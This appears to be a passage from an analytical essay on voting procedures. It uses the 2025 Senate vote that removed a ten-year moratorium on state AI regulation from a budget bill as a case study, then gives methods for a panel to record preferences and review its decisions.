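Even an overwhelming vote may reveal little. In July 2025, for example, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from President Trump's tax and spending bill, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Under the moratorium, states that regulated AI would have lost access to certain federal funds.

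If every senator had voted sincerely, removing the moratorium could have lowered senators' average utility by 0.01 at most. But the Senate had looked far more divided four days earlier. The Texas Tribune (2025) named four Republicans who strongly opposed the moratorium and reported that most of the 47 Democrats seemed to oppose it too. All 47 Democrats and those four Republicans would have made 51 votes. If the true split was 51 to 49, average utility could have changed by anything from −0.49 to 0.51.

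At least one of the 99 votes was not sincere. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the moratorium, voted to remove it. He had probably accepted that he would lose. Hendrix (2025) reports in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* that Cruz urged the chamber to remove the provision after a compromise collapsed. His vote was not the kind of strategic vote that Enelow modelled, because voting against your own preference cannot improve the result when only two options are left. The roll call does not show how many other supporters of the moratorium also voted to remove it.

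The one vote against removal, from Senator Thom Tillis, is also ambiguous. Tillis, a Republican, opposed the whole bill. He may have wanted the moratorium, or he may have wanted to leave a divisive provision in a bill he hoped would fail. The bill later passed 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

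The compromise Cruz negotiated with Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the four Republican opponents, never came to a vote. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including ones that protect children and musicians. But Blackburn backed out and joined Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium.

Two explanations fit her change of course. She may always have wanted to remove the moratorium and accepted the compromise as insurance, until she saw that she could win outright. Or she may have learned that the compromise was worse than she thought. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that campaigners said they had found a loophole that would cost her state, Tennessee, some of its own protections. Blackburn said that the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She would have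 voted the same way whether she had changed her beliefs about how others would vote or about the policy.

We also don't know whether the compromise would have won. Cruz said it could have "passed easily", but he had an interest in saying so. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* also describes momentum behind it. If there were only 51 opponents, including Blackburn, and she had switched to support the compromise, the vote would have been tied and the vice president could have broken the tie. If more Republicans were privately opposed, her switch would not have changed the result.

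Cantwell called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. She evidently preferred no moratorium to a five-year one, but a reviewer would also need to know how much worse she thought a ten-year moratorium would be.

Plenty of evidence outside the roll call shows that people cared. Thirty-seven state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had spoken out against the moratorium, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*. California alone had 20 laws and 30 proposals at risk, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Technology groups lobbied hard for the moratorium. But lobbying depends on money and organisation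 as well as on how strongly people feel, and none of this evidence puts the two sides' gains and losses on a common scale.

Some of the provision's opponents may have had reasons unrelated to AI. Cantwell had warned that it put $42 billion of broadband funding at risk, so a senator from a rural state could have voted to remove the provision for that reason alone.

The 99–1 vote did not settle the disagreement. Months later, Cruz told Fox News that the White House was driving continued talks about another attempt.

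### What to record before the vote

A reviewer could have answered most of these questions with a short confidential form from each senator. A safety panel can ask its members to fill one in before the first ballot. It should cover:

- a ranking of every option, including compromises that may never reach a ballot
- a score for each option and for the existing rule, with an agreed description of what the top and bottom of the scale mean
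- the chance that each option would win each later ballot it might enter
- the member's estimates of the main risks and costs, separate from the scores

The panel should also keep a dated copy of the agenda, the thresholds and the estimates behind them.

If members find scores too difficult, they can mark the strong and weak preferences in their rankings, as Abbaszadeh and colleagues propose. Even one numerical question per member can help. In research that Anshelevich and colleagues survey, it makes the worst-case welfare loss grow in proportion to the number of options rather than to the square of that number.

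Someone outside the panel should hold the forms until the decision is final, so that the scores cannot affect the result and members have less reason to exaggerate. Members still have some reason to exaggerate if they expect the panel to use the scores to set its next thresholds.

### Comparing the same members under another procedure

The most informative test uses the recorded preferences to work out what the same members would have chosen under another procedure. The reviewer changes only the order, the thresholds or the type of ballot, and keeps the members, options and scores the same. Comparing this year's panel with last year's would mix the effect of the procedure with the effects of changes in the members and the rules. Lehtinen's simulations follow the same principle by having one set of artificial voters vote both sincerely and strategically.

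For an amendment vote, the reviewer should work out the result once with sincere votes and once with the votes implied by members' recorded beliefs. If Enelow's model predicts that A will vote for the audit but A voted for the licence, A was reasoning differently, and the reviewer shouldn't use the model to explain the result.

Bonus votes are easier to check. Members have no reason to vote insincerely on separate yes-or-no proposals, so the reviewer can remove the bonus votes and recount.

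A single decision is weak evidence either way, since even a well-chosen threshold sometimes gives a bad result. Five decisions aren't much better. A procedure that beats simple majority 60% of the time has a 68% chance of beating it in at least three of five decisions, compared with a 50% chance for a procedure that beats it only half the time.

### Testing the utility scale

The reviewer should then check how far the conclusion depends on comparing members' utilities. For a choice between two options, the reviewer can divide the losers' total losses from the change by the winners' total gains. The result is the factor by which the winners' stakes would have to be multiplied, relative to the losers', for the change to break even.

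In the running example, moving from the audit to the licence means C loses 1 while A and B gain 0.2 in total, so the factor is 5. The audit is therefore still better even if the scale is off by a fairly large amount. In the example where D replaces B, moving from the licence to the audit means A and D lose 1.1 in total while C gains 1. The factor is only 1.1, so a reviewer should treat the two rules as equally good.

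Publishing this factor is better than publishing a verdict, because members who know the industry can then argue about whether C might have only a fifth as much at stake as the scale suggests. The reviewer should also repeat the calculation without any options that had no chance of winning, since these can distort a 0-to-1 scale.

### Signs that something went wrong

| Sign | How to find it |
|---|---|
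| Members misjudged later ballots | Compare their forecasts with the later votes, and use the rankings for ballots that never took place |
| Only one bloc voted strategically | For each group, count the first-ballot votes that differ from the sincere vote |
| A late option changed the result | Work out the result again without it |
| The estimates behind a threshold were poor | Recalculate the threshold from the recorded scores |

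Misjudged ballots can raise welfare, as A's and B's pessimism about the licence did. The reviewer should still report such a mistake, because the panel cannot rely on repeating it.

If one bloc voted strategically, the reviewer can replace its votes with sincere ones and see whether the winner changes. If strategic voting recurs, the panel could vote on the extreme options first, which removes most of the incentive for it.

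A late addition needs a closer look when the new option loses but changes which of the original options wins, as a killer amendment does. A late withdrawal can have a similar effect, as the Senate's abandoned compromise may have had, so the reviewer should also put back any option that was withdrawn.

A poor estimate changes the result only if the number of yes votes fell between the threshold the panel used and the one it should have used. Suppose a panel of 21 required 17 votes for a licence, and the recorded scores show that 14 would have been right. If the licence got 15 votes, the error blocked a rule that should have passed. If it got 11 or 19, the result would have been the same under either threshold, and the panel only needs to correct the threshold before the next decision.
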